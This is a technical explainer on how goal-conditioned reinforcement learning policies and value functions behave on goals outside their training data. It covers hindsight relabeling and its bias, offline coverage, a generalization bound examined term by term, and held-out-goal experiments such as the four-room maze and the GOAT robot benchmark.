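# How goal-conditioned policies and value functions behave on goals outside their training data

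## Goal-conditioned learning and five ways a goal can be unfamiliar

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many goals and takes the current goal as an input. In reinforcement learning generally, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. The reward usually defines a single task, so a robot arm that has learned to push a box to the left edge of a table must start over to learn to push it to the right edge. A goal-conditioned arm receives the target position along with its sensor readings, so one neural network can handle both edges and the points between them. The idea goes back at least to 1993, when Leslie Kaelbling proposed using each step of experience to update a separate value function for every goal, as Matthews, Jackson and colleagues recount in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All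 at Once* (2026).

Such a network accepts any input of the right format, so it still returns an action for a target position far off the table, and usually an estimate of how well the attempt will go. How reliable those outputs are depends on what is new about the goal.

### States, actions, goals and values

An agent in a maze of square cells illustrates the basic terms. The state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the cell it stands in. An action is one step up, down, left or right. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A goal is a condition that a state either meets or fails. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents a goal as a function that returns 1 for states that meet it and 0 for the rest. In a maze, the goal is usually one cell. In the paper's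 robot experiments, it is a position for a box or a puck, within a small tolerance. The arm's posture does not matter, so many states meet the same goal.

A goal-conditioned policy chooses an action based on both the state and the goal, so in the same grid cell it might step left for one goal and right for another. A goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), estimates how good state s is for reaching goal g. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) represented this function with a single network that takes both s and g as input, so that what the network learns about one goal can carry over to nearby goals.

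The rating's scale depends on the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. If the agent earns 1 on first reaching the goal and nothing before, a goal d steps away by the shortest route has a value of γ^d, the convention in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026). With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 when the agent is at the goal, 0.9 when the goal is one step away, 0.35 at ten steps, and 0.005 at fifty. *GTRL* (2026) sets d to infinity for a goal that no route reaches, which makes the value 0. The step count d is called the temporal distance, and it equals the logarithm of the value to base γ.

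The formula is exact only when actions are deterministic. On a slippery floor where each step succeeds half the time, a goal one cell away has a value of about 0.82 instead of 0.9, because the agent may need several tries. *GTRL* proves that randomness can make the true value lower than γ^d but never higher.

Values for distant goals also bunch together near zero. With γ = 0.9, a goal ninety steps away has a value below 0.0001, so a very small network error hides the difference between a distant goal and an unreachable one. With γ = 0.99, the same goal has a value of 0.40.

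Other systems give the agent a reward of −1 for each step. In *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), the value is minus the number of steps to the goal. With discounting, it becomes −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), where d is the number of steps, as Opryshko, Quan and colleagues derive in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For γ = 0.9, an unreachable goal has a value of −10, compared with 0 on the other discounted scale, but the two scales carry the same information.

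### Hindsight relabeling on one failed trajectory

An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so nearly all its early attempts receive no reward and it learns almost nothing from them. The standard remedy is hindsight relabeling, which trains the agent on a recorded trajectory as if a state it actually reached had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

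Suppose a user sends the agent to the exit of the maze, cell X. The agent starts in A, steps right to B, right again to C, then up to D, and time runs out. Under the original goal the trajectory yields three training examples, one per step, and none of them earns a reward. Taking each later cell as the goal yields six more:

| State | Action | New goal | Steps to reach it | Value shown (γ = 0.9) |
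|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | B | 1 | 0.90 |
| A | right | C | 2 | 0.81 |
| A | right | D | 3 | 0.73 |
| B | right | C | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | right | D | 2 | 0.81 |
| C | up | D | 1 | 0.90 |

The simplest version of the method uses only the three rows whose goal is the last state reached, D. Pairing every state with every later state gives 5,050 pairs in a 100-step trajectory, so practical systems draw a sample. An imitation learner treats a row as an instruction ("in A, with goal D, go right"), while a value learner uses it as evidence about distance. The recorded step count gives only a lower bound on the true value, because an agent that wanders on its way to D takes more steps than the best route needs. In this trajectory, every count happens to be the shortest possible.

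Relabeling is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses. A step to the right in the maze has the same result whatever goal the agent was pursuing. Relabeling requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal. Matthews and colleagues list two other assumptions: the reward for each goal is all or nothing, and a function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The second fails for goals like "stand next to a tree", because the many states that satisfy it also satisfy other goals.

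Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabeling on a toy task in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. A standard value-learning network solved the task only up to n = 13. With relabeling, the same network solved it up to n = 50, where there are more than a quadrillion possible targets, so the agent must have been reaching goals it had never encountered. This is generalization to unfamiliar goals, though in a task where every string can be reached from every other. Relabeling adds only examples of goals the agent did reach, so by itself it provides no evidence about goals the agent cannot reach.

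### Online training and offline datasets

The bit-flipping agent trained online. It acted, stored the episode in a memory called the replay buffer, updated its networks from the buffer, and acted again with the improved policy. Online training helps correct errors in the value function. If the value function overrates a cell behind a wall, the policy sends the agent into the wall, and the failed attempt enters the buffer under its original goal.

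An offline dataset is a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and the agent learns from it without acting. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents this setting as promising for large-scale pre-training on existing data. But because the agent doesn't act during training, its mistaken estimates are never tested. If it learns a value higher than the true one, this overestimate remains unless the training method pushes it down.

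In offline learning, the way the data was collected determines which goals will be unfamiliar. OGBench, the benchmark that Opryshko and colleagues use, offers the same mazes with up to three kinds of dataset: an imperfect expert traveling to random goals, short trajectories that an agent must join together to cross the maze, and random exploration. The first kind may contain many trips between opposite corners, while the second may contain none.

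### Five kinds of unfamiliar goal

Yang and colleagues treat the network's input as a state-goal pair, and call a test out of distribution whenever its pairs come from a different distribution than the training pairs. The definition is sound but very broad, and it groups together cases that call for opposite behavior. A larger maze with a west wing, a central hall and an east wing helps to separate these cases.

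1. An uncovered goal lies in a region that no training trajectory enters. The recordings stay in the west wing and the hall, and the user asks for a cell in the east wing.
2. A new pairing joins a start and a goal that are each familiar but never occurred in one trajectory. Some recordings run from the west wing to the hall, others from the hall to the east wing, and the user asks for the whole trip.
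3. A distant goal lies more steps away than any goal in training. The recordings cover every corridor in trips of ten steps or fewer, and the user asks for a cell forty steps off.
4. A cut-off goal is a real state that no sequence of actions reaches from the present one. The door from the hall to the east wing locks behind the agent, and the user asks it to return to the hall.
5. An impossible goal is a description that no state matches. The user enters coordinates in the middle of a solid wall, or supplies a picture of the maze with the agent in two cells at once.

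Goals can be uncovered to different degrees. Schaul and colleagues separate interpolation, where held-out goals are scattered among the training goals, from extrapolation, where training omits every goal in one room of a four-room maze. Even in the extrapolation test, the agent had encountered the missing room's cells as states, but never as goals. Hindsight relabeling mostly closes this gap, because it can turn nearly any cell the agent visits into a goal. In Yang and colleagues' point-reaching task, the training trajectories and goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle, but the tests include the lower half, where there is little data on either states or goals.

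When only the pairing of start and goal is new, the training data can contain everything the agent needs. Shortest routes obey the triangle inequality, which *Transitive RL* (2025) turns into a learning rule: the distance from s to g is at most the distance from s to a waypoint w plus the distance from w to g. If a hall is ten steps from the start and the goal is twelve steps from the hall, the shortest trip takes at most 22 steps and has a value of at least 0.098 at γ = 0.9. Joining parts of different trajectories in this way is called stitching, and *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats it as a form of combinatorial generalization. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) distinguishes trajectories that share an exact waypoint from those that only pass near each other, where the network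 has to generalize across the gap. It also points out that the states between a familiar start and a familiar goal may be unfamiliar. In its box-moving task, an agent can drop a box too early and reach an arrangement that never appeared in training.

Every distant goal is also a new pairing, though some new pairings are between nearby states. Distance adds a further difficulty because small errors have more steps in which to add up. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the effect of length. They say a policy generalizes over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs closer than some threshold makes it optimal for all pairs. The short trips must cover the entire state space, and the paper explicitly excludes completely unseen states, so the result does not help with uncovered goals.

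The last two kinds, cut-off goals and impossible goals, come from *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024), which studies agents that generate their own subgoals, some of which cannot be reached. A cut-off goal cannot be reached from the agent's current state but can be reached from others, while an impossible goal cannot be reached from any state. In the paper's grid world, the agent collects a sword and a shield and can never put either down, so once it holds the sword, every state without the sword is cut off. The impossible targets range from the plausible, such as an agent surrounded by lava in a layout the game never produces, to the absurd, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Whether a goal is impossible also depends on the tolerance for success. If arriving within half a cell counts, a point just inside the face of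 a wall is reachable.

In this list, "uncovered", "new pairing" and "distant" describe the training data, whereas "cut-off" and "impossible" describe the world. A goal can be both uncovered and impossible, and a network that has only the data may have no way to tell an unexplored but reachable east wing from a bricked-up one. If the goal is reachable, its true value is positive and some action is best. If it is cut-off or impossible, its true value is 0 and no action is better than another. When a network assigns a high value to a goal it never trained on, it may be generalizing successfully or overestimating, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

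### Success, value and the manner of failure

Papers in this field usually lead with the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. The success rate doesn't measure whether the value estimate is right, or whether the agent's behavior is orderly or senseless when it fails. People often infer one of these three things (success, an accurate value estimate, and orderly failure) from another, but none of them reliably indicates the others.

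A policy can be good even when its value estimates are wrong, because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions correctly. If stepping left is truly worth 0.81 and stepping right 0.66, estimates of 0.40 and 0.30 lead to the same choice. Schaul and colleagues saw this when they compressed the table of true values for a four-room maze into varying numbers of dimensions. A low number was enough for an optimal policy, though adding more dimensions kept reducing the error in the values.

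Opryshko and colleagues took a trained policy that reached 1.4% of its goals in a giant maze and, without changing it, gave it nearby subgoals from a search that used the agent's own value function as a map. Success rose to 78.6%, so both the policy and the value function were already usable over short distances. Over long distances, the same kind of value function can contain what they call "wormholes", pairs of states that look close in value but have no short route between them. A common source is overgeneralization, in which the network gives high values to states that look close to the goal but are many steps away. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds this error in maps of the values that standard networks learn for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. For example, if two cells on either side of a wall are thirty steps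 apart by corridor, the true value of one with the other as the goal is 0.04, but a network that judges distance by coordinates will put it near 0.9.

The way a policy fails is measured least. I call a failure orderly if an observer could still describe the behavior as an attempt at something, such as walking to the nearest reachable point and stopping there. I call it senseless if the policy circles, jitters, or drives off in a direction unrelated to the goal.

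In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two agents missed goals on the lower half of a circle, but in different ways. One had learned inflated values for actions absent from the data, and it traced odd paths. The other had trained with a method that pushes such values down, and its paths stayed within the upper half, where the data lay. Both count as failures in a success rate, but the difference would matter to a person standing next to the robot.

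A policy can also reach its goals through disorderly behavior. In the maze tests of *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one established method had a competitive success rate, but its policies relied heavily on colliding with walls, which hurt its performance in larger mazes.

The success rate is uninformative for cut-off and impossible goals because it is zero by definition. For these goals, we can only examine whether the value estimate is close to 0 and how the agent behaves.

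## What training on relabeled goals settles about goals never seen

Training pushes a network's value for a goal toward 0 only if some examples record a failure to reach that goal. Hindsight relabeling produces almost no such examples, because every relabeled goal is a state that the agent went on to reach. In the maze trajectory from A to D, all six relabeled rows record a success. If the maze contains a cell that can't be reached from A, no trajectory that starts in A can produce a row pairing A with that cell.

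Most systems also keep some of the original goals. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which a sample keeps its original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is 4 or 8, so about a fifth or a ninth of the samples can show a failed attempt. A failure is weak evidence that a goal is unreachable, since the agent may instead have had a poor policy and run out of time. Offline training can drop even this evidence. Yang and colleagues relabel every sample in seven of their nine groups of robot tasks, and they keep only trajectories whose achieved goals lie inside the training region.

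A relabeled row shows that the goal can be reached after that action, but not that the action was a good one. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, treat each trajectory as a demonstration for the states it visited, and note that the demonstration is guaranteed to be optimal only for the next state. When they added a plain imitation loss to goal-conditioned value learning, performance dropped. The loss helped only when they applied it just to actions that the value function rated as bringing the agent closer to the goal.

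Value learning can separate a short success from a long one, but it has nothing to compare when an action closes off a goal for good. In the maze whose door locks behind the agent, relabeling pairs the step through the door only with goals beyond it, never with the hall. The network still returns a value for that step with the hall as the goal, based on similar rows, such as those recorded just inside the hall, whose values are high because the hall is close.

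The bit-flipping agent of Andrychowicz and colleagues reached goals it had never observed. But relabeled data contain no information about such goals, so an agent's behavior on them comes from how its network generalizes.

### Hindsight bias

When chance affects outcomes, relabeling distorts values even for familiar goals because it removes failures from the training examples. Researchers call this error hindsight bias. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) shows it in a small gridworld, where an agent starts in the bottom left corner and must walk around a cliff to a goal in the bottom right. The path along the edge is short but risky, because noise sometimes pushes the agent sideways. When the agent falls, relabeling replaces the goal with a state the agent did reach, so the examples for the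 original goal don't include the fall. An agent trained this way takes the path along the edge.

As an invented example, suppose the edge path takes seven steps, six of which each carry a 10% chance of a fall, while a detour takes eleven safe steps. With γ = 0.95, the detour is worth 0.95^11, or 0.57, and the edge path is worth 0.95^7 × 0.9^6, or 0.37, so the detour is better. In purely relabeled data, though, every edge-path trajectory labeled with the real goal survived all six risky steps. The estimated chance of a fall is therefore 0, the edge path appears to be worth 0.95^7, or 0.70, and the agent prefers it.

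Value learning needs next states s′ drawn with their true probability p(s′ | s, a), but relabeling distorts this probability because it picks the goal g after the next state has occurred. Schroecker and Isbell show that this is the same as drawing s′ from p(s′ | s, a, g), the probability given that the agent later reached g. Schramm and colleagues derive the exact distortion, which multiplies the true probability of each next state by the chance of ending up at g from s′, divided by the chance of ending up at g from s after action a. On the cliff edge, this ratio is 1/0.9 for a safe step, which raises its probability from 0.9 to 1, and 0 for a fall, which lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.

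Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, give an extreme example of the same effect. They take an arbitrary finite environment and add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In an environment with 100 states, this action reaches any particular goal about once in 100 tries. Relabeling counts every jump as a success because it replaces the goal with the state where the agent landed. They prove that value learning with relabeled goals overestimates the action's value for every goal and every unfrozen state, and in their experiments the agent learns to always choose this action.

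Two methods restore the missing failures in different ways. Schramm and colleagues add goals drawn uniformly from the whole goal space, then reweight the samples. The uniform goals are necessary because hindsight samples alone give a fall near the cliff a probability of 0, which no reweighting can raise to 10%. A tiny share of uniform goals is enough, and the paper uses 1% in the value updates.

Schroecker and Isbell instead estimate how often each action leads to each goal. A fall then counts against the action that caused it, because it is recorded as reaching the bottom of the cliff, which lowers the estimated probability of reaching the real goal. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that slides an object to a target. Ordinary relabeling also solved the standard, deterministic version of the task. After they added noise that grew with the size of the arm's movements, ordinary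 relabeling learned quickly at first but settled on a noticeably worse policy than theirs.

Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabeling is unbiased in a deterministic environment if every target state is reachable from every starting state. A locked door violates that condition without any randomness. Even where the condition holds, the theorem concerns the average update over the pairs that training samples, so a wrong value for a pair that training never samples can persist indefinitely.

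### Two kinds of error in one corridor

Several sources of error can inflate a learned value at once. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) deal with hindsight bias by working only in deterministic environments, and they use a separate remedy for over-optimistic estimates. A deterministic corridor can be used to separate two further errors, one from unseen actions and one from unseen goals.

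The corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the recordings, an agent walks back and forth between cells 0 and 6 and never steps right from cell 6. It senses only the number of its own cell.

The first error comes from an action missing from the data, and it can make the policy fail even on a goal the data cover. Value learning uses bootstrapping, so the training target for one cell includes the network's own estimate for the next cell. The simplest target uses the highest estimate over all actions in that next cell, including actions nobody tried. Suppose the goal is cell 2 and the network happens to give the untried step right from cell 6 a value of 0.95. The true value is only 0.53, because the agent would have to come back from cell 7. The data contain no example of that step to correct the estimate, so 0.95 becomes the value of cell 6. At cell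 5, stepping right then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.86, while stepping left toward the goal is worth 0.73, so the agent moves away from a goal only three steps to its left. At cell 4, stepping right appears to be worth 0.77 and stepping left is worth 0.81, so the agent still goes left, but a larger initial error would affect cells farther away.

Taking the highest estimate makes this worse than ordinary noise because it selects the untried action whose value is most overestimated. Yang and colleagues note that even a policy trained to stay near the dataset can output unseen actions while the value function is learning. One of their countermeasures is expectile regression, a loss that can penalize overestimates more than underestimates. Pessimistic value learning goes further by directly lowering the values of unseen actions.

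The second error concerns goal 9, which no recording reaches. The relabeled rows all fit the rule that the value is 0.9 raised to the distance between the two cells. A network that extends this rule smoothly gives goal 9 a value from cell 0 of 0.9^9, about 0.39. That is correct if the corridor is open, but the true value is 0 if a wall stands between cells 7 and 8. The recordings are identical in both cases, so no training method can use them to tell which case holds, even with a million more recordings of the same walk.

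Adding random goals, as Schramm and colleagues do, replaces one guess with another. Suppose the learner pairs every recorded step with goal 9 and bootstraps only from recorded actions. None of these steps earns a reward, and all end in cells 0 to 6. The highest value among those cells is therefore at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be 0. If the learner also bootstraps from the untried step right from cell 6, and the network gives that step its smooth value of 0.73, the estimate at cell 0 returns to 0.39.

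| How the learner values goal 9 from cell 0 | Estimate | Error if the corridor is open | Error if a wall blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the distance rule smoothly | 0.39 | 0 | +0.39 |
| Adds random goals, trusts only recorded actions | 0 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Splits the difference | 0.19 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

Correcting the first error can cause the second. To reach cell 9, the agent must step right from cell 6, which is an unseen action. A method that lowers the value of every unseen action prevents the bad turn at cell 5 but also discourages the agent from using the open corridor. Actionable Models, a robot-learning method that a later section covers, likewise lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

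The harm from a wrong value depends on how the value is used. If the agent only has to head for cell 9, always stepping right is optimal in the open corridor and loses nothing in the walled one, where every action is worth 0. The error matters when values are used to choose between goals. Suppose a second corridor, fully recorded, leads from cell 0 to a charger 14 steps away, and cell 9 also has a charger. The known charger is worth 0.23. With an estimate of 0.39 for cell 9, the agent picks the unexplored charger, which gains 0.16 if the corridor is open and loses all 0.23 if it is walled.

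The data don't determine the values of unseen goals, so much depends on the design of the network. *Recursive Value Learning* and similar work use the same kinds of recordings with different structures, but the clearest evidence comes from *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It swaps the networks of two existing methods, one that normally uses a plain network and one whose network always obeys the triangle inequality. Building the right structure into the value function reduced overgeneralization, while the second method became severely unstable with a plain network. In the corridor, however, the triangle inequality permits both worlds, since the distance from cell 0 can be either 9 or infinite without violating it.

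Formal guarantees for offline learning usually avoid the problem by assuming coverage. Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, prove that one such algorithm is efficient if the dataset covers the policy it should learn and the network class can represent the right solution. This requirement is mild by the field's standards, since the data needn't cover every possible policy. But the dataset still doesn't cover the policy that walks to cell 9, because coverage fails at cell 6.

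### A generalization bound, term by term

Yang and colleagues try to do without that coverage. They regard weighted imitation learning as ordinary supervised learning, with a state-goal pair as the input and an action as the label, and borrow a bound from the theory of domain generalization. The quantity they bound is the loss: the expert policy's value minus the learned policy's value, averaged over the start-goal pairs in the test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

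loss ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × [imitation loss + expert estimation gap + distribution shift + sample-size term]

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. The four terms in the bracket have the following meanings.

- The imitation loss measures how far the learned policy is from the policy it copies, on the training pairs. The copied policy is a stand-in for the expert, made by giving more weight to the better actions in the dataset.
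- The expert estimation gap is the distance between that stand-in and the true expert, again on the training pairs. Discarding poor actions can shrink it, but discarding too many leaves little to learn from.
- The distribution shift compares the test pairs with the training pairs. It is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2.
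- The sample-size term is √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m), where m is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

With Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, the multiplier in front of the bracket is 2 / 0.02², or 5,000. In their setup the agent earns 1 on every step it spends at the goal, so neither a policy's value nor the loss can exceed 1 / 0.02, or 50. Once the bracket is larger than 0.01, the bound is above 50 and allows every possible outcome, including a policy that never reaches any goal.

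The four terms must sum to less than 0.01, and each is hard to get that low even alone. The first two use total variation distance, which is 1 for any two deterministic policies that choose different actions, however slight the difference. An arm that moves a millimeter less than the expert therefore counts as completely different. Getting the sample-size term below 0.01 takes about 11 billion samples for a policy network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, roughly the size in the paper's experiments. The largest dataset has 20,000 trajectories of 50 steps, and relabeling every state with every later one gives about 25 million pairs. Those pairs also overlap heavily, while the textbook lemma behind the term assumes independent samples.

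Only the shift term concerns unseen goals. If the test and training pairs do not overlap, it equals 2, and the bound on the loss is at least 10,000, which is 200 times the worst possible loss. A tighter proof could halve the term, but the bound would still far exceed the worst possible loss. The term stays under 0.01 only if no set of pairs differs in probability between training and test by more than half a percentage point, in which case the test is hardly out of distribution.

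Because the term counts pairs, it is 2 in three very different situations: when goal 9 is in the open corridor, when goal 9 is behind the wall, and when the agent must go from the west wing to the east wing but the recordings contain only the two halves of the route, never both ends together. An agent can often make the trip between wings by stitching the halves together, but it can never reach goal 9 behind the wall.

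### Reweighting toward uniform coverage

A designer seldom knows the test distribution in advance, so Yang and colleagues look for the training distribution with the smallest worst-case shift. In their second theorem, they prove that it is the uniform one when the test distribution can be any that gives no single pair a probability above a cap C. With |X| possible pairs, uniform training has a worst-case shift of 2(1 − 1/(C|X|)), and any non-uniform training distribution has a larger one. They conclude from this that training should give more weight to rare pairs.

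The corridor has 121 pairs of start and goal. The recordings cover at most 49 of them, those with both cells between 0 and 6, and the other 72 have no data. Let C be 1/72, so that a test can be uniform over the uncovered pairs. Uniform training over all 121 pairs would have a worst-case shift of 0.81. But reweighting multiplies each pair's probability by a positive factor, so the uncovered pairs stay at probability 0. At best, it produces a uniform distribution over the 49 covered pairs, and the shift against a test on the other 72 is still 2. Schramm and colleagues ran into this obstacle with falls near the cliff and solved it by drawing new goals.

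The theorem still applies where the data cover every pair, even thinly, but its guarantee is weak. At γ = 0.98, the worst-case shift stays below 0.01 only if C exceeds the uniform probability by at most about half a percent, which allows almost no variety of tests.

The method that Yang and colleagues built on the theorem departs from it. Estimating how common each state-goal pair is gets difficult in high dimensions, so they train five value networks and give more weight to pairs on which the five disagree. The weights run from 0.5 to 1, so no pair counts more than twice as much as another. This shifts training only mildly toward uniform coverage. The bound is far too loose to reflect such a small change, so any benefit has to come from the weighting's effect on the network.

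*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) adds new state-goal pairs instead of reweighting the old ones. It samples future states from a learned model and trains an imitation policy with those states as goals, which significantly improved results on OGBench tasks that require stitching. The model combines steps already in the recordings. In the corridor, it could supply a missing pair such as cell 0 with goal 6, but not a goal beyond cell 6, because no recorded step leads there.

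### The expert that the theory assumes

The theory is more useful as a guide to design than as a guarantee. The expert estimation gap gives a reason to copy good actions more than bad ones, and to drop the worst. The sample-size term gives a reason to relabel, and the shift term gives a reason to prefer broad data. The experiments in the next section test several of these suggestions. But lowering an upper limit need not lower the loss, especially when the limit is 200 times the largest possible loss. Yang and colleagues write that weighted imitation has theoretical guarantees for out-of-distribution goals, but the arithmetic doesn't support that claim.

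They also assume that the expert policy itself generalizes across state-goal pairs, and much of their argument depends on this. Without this assumption, they say, the question of generalization is meaningless. Some tasks, such as their point-reaching task, clearly satisfy it. There the best action is always to move straight toward the goal, by at most one unit in each dimension, and one short formula covers every start and every goal. A network that learns the formula from the upper half of the circle also has the right actions for the lower half. Another policy that may satisfy the assumption is one that heads for a distant goal exactly as it heads for a waypoint on the way there, a property that Myers and colleagues call planning invariance.

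If we put a wall across the lower half of the plane, the formula fails there and the expert has to go around. The training examples from the upper half don't change, and neither does the right-hand side of the bound, because none of its four terms measures what the expert does outside the training distribution.

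## Experiments that hold out a region of goals

Researchers can test generalization directly by leaving a region of goals out of training and then giving the agent goals in that region. The outcome depends on the learning method and on whether the behavior that works in the training region also works outside it.

### The fourth room

"Universal Value Function Approximators" (Schaul et al., 2015) reports the earliest of these tests. Schaul and colleagues gave the network the true values for the training goals, so the results measure generalization and not the difficulty of learning values from experience. In the easier test, the training goals were a random half of the cells in a one-room gridworld with lava. The network's values for the other half were good enough to act on.

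The harder test was the four-room maze in which training omitted the goals in the fourth room. Schaul and colleagues scored each policy on a scale where random movement gets 0% and optimal behavior gets 100%. In the fourth room, the score was only 24%, plus or minus 8 percentage points. The score falls when the agent arrives late, so it is not a success rate. Schaul and colleagues describe the policy as likely to reach the test goals.

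The agent did better than chance because the network processed states and goals with partly shared layers, so what it learned about a cell as a state could carry over to the same cell as a goal. The network also learned the held-out goals quickly once training included them. In a three-room version of the lava world, it performed well on them after about 1,000 samples, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000.

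The paper's largest test used the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with each pellet on the screen as a separate goal. Schaul and colleagues trained the network on the value functions for 29 pellets, then compared its predictions for five others with value functions learned separately for each. Maps of the predicted and learned values looked alike, but the researchers describe their check of the resulting behavior as preliminary and non-quantitative.

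*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) repeated the four-room test with an agent that also learns values for multi-step skills. The agent reached goals in the unseen room in the optimal number of steps, outperforming the plain network, so the maze itself did not limit performance to 24%.

### Half a circle of training data

Yang and colleagues began with the point-reaching task described earlier, in which the recordings lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. They tested goals all the way around that circle and around a second circle of radius 20. They used three datasets: ten clean expert trajectories, ten noisy ones and fifty noisy ones.

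About half of the test goals on the smaller circle are in the covered half. A policy that reached all of those and none of the goals below them would score about 50%, so a score near 50% could come from a policy that doesn't generalize at all.

Hindsight Q-learning uses relabeled data to train a network to rate every action for every goal, and then trains a policy to output the action with the highest rating. With ten trajectories, clean or noisy, it reached no test goals on either circle. It failed even on goals in the covered half, so the novelty of the goals can't be the reason. As in the corridor example, the network overrated unseen actions, and the policy followed odd paths.

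The pessimistic method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), penalizes the ratings of such actions. Yang and colleagues combined it with relabeling, as Actionable Models does. Trained on ten clean trajectories, the combined method reached 39% of the goals on the smaller circle and 1% on the larger one, and its paths stayed in the upper half. Trained on fifty noisy trajectories, it reached 84% and 75%.

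Behavioral cloning, which copies the recorded actions for the recorded goals, had the opposite weakness. On clean data it reached 67% of the near goals and 45% of the far ones, close to the best far-goal score on that dataset (48%). On ten noisy trajectories it fell to 29% and 6%, because it copied the noise along with the good steps.

Weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning (WGCSL) also copies recorded actions, but it relabels the goals and gives more weight to actions that led to good outcomes. It was the most consistent of the existing methods, reaching 82%, 94% and 96% of the near goals on the three datasets and 40%, 53% and 81% of the far ones.

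The task favors methods that extrapolate, because moving straight toward the goal is the best action everywhere on the plane. The larger circle requires no new behavior, since steps toward goals ten and twenty units away are capped at the same length. CQL's conservatism can only hurt performance here. Even so, WGCSL with ten trajectories missed about half or more of the far goals.

### The robot benchmark

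Yang and colleagues then built a larger test from simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches, pushes, picks up or slides, and a humanlike hand moves its fingers to target positions. The tasks form nine groups, each with its own dataset. In the Push Left-Right group, the object starts and ends on the right side of the table in every recording. The familiar task keeps the start and the goal on the right, and three held-out tasks move the start, the goal, or both to the left. Other groups split the space into near and far, or low and high.

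The recordings come from a trained agent that took random actions 30% of the time, with additional noise. The nine groups contain 9 familiar tasks and 17 held-out ones. Yang and colleagues tested each method on 200 random goals per task and averaged the results over five training runs.

In 4 of the 17 held-out tasks, only the starting position is unfamiliar, and the goal lies in the covered region. By my arithmetic, WGCSL succeeds 69% of the time on those four and 60% on the other thirteen. For the hand, the paper does not divide the recordings, because the space has too many dimensions, and instead tests on a wider range of goals.

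The next table gives the average success rates. The last column, also arithmetic, divides held-out success by familiar success.

| Method | Type | Familiar goals | Held-out goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% | 75% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| IQL with relabeling | Weighted imitation | 89.3% | 60.0% | 67% |
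| MARWIL with relabeling | Weighted imitation | 88.5% | 53.1% | 60% |
| CQL with relabeling | Pessimistic | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| MSG with relabeling | Pessimistic | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| GCSL | Plain imitation, relabeled | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Hindsight Q-learning | Values without pessimism | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Behavioral cloning | Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

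GOAT, the method Yang and colleagues propose, ranks first with or without expectile regression. The six weighted imitation methods score within 8 points of each other on familiar goals, but their scores span 30 points on held-out goals. A researcher who tested only familiar goals would have had little reason to prefer GOAT to GoFAR.

Success on held-out goals also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. WGCSL reaches 98% of the held-out goals when the arm only has to move its gripper to the left side, but 17% when it has to slide a puck to the far region. No method exceeds 29% on that sliding task.

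### What GOAT adds to imitation

GOAT trains its policy to reproduce recorded actions, and three factors multiplied together decide how much each recorded step counts.

1. The advantage weight favors steps that turned out well. The advantage A is the reward for the step, plus 0.98 times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It is positive if the step brought the agent closer to the goal than its typical behavior would have. The weight is e^(2A), capped at 10.
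2. The selection weight almost discards poor steps. It is 1 for steps whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. In seven of the nine groups the threshold rises during training until only the best fifth of steps keep their full weight.
3. The uncertainty weight is the mild reweighting described earlier, which runs from 0.5 to 1 and favors pairs on which five value networks disagree.

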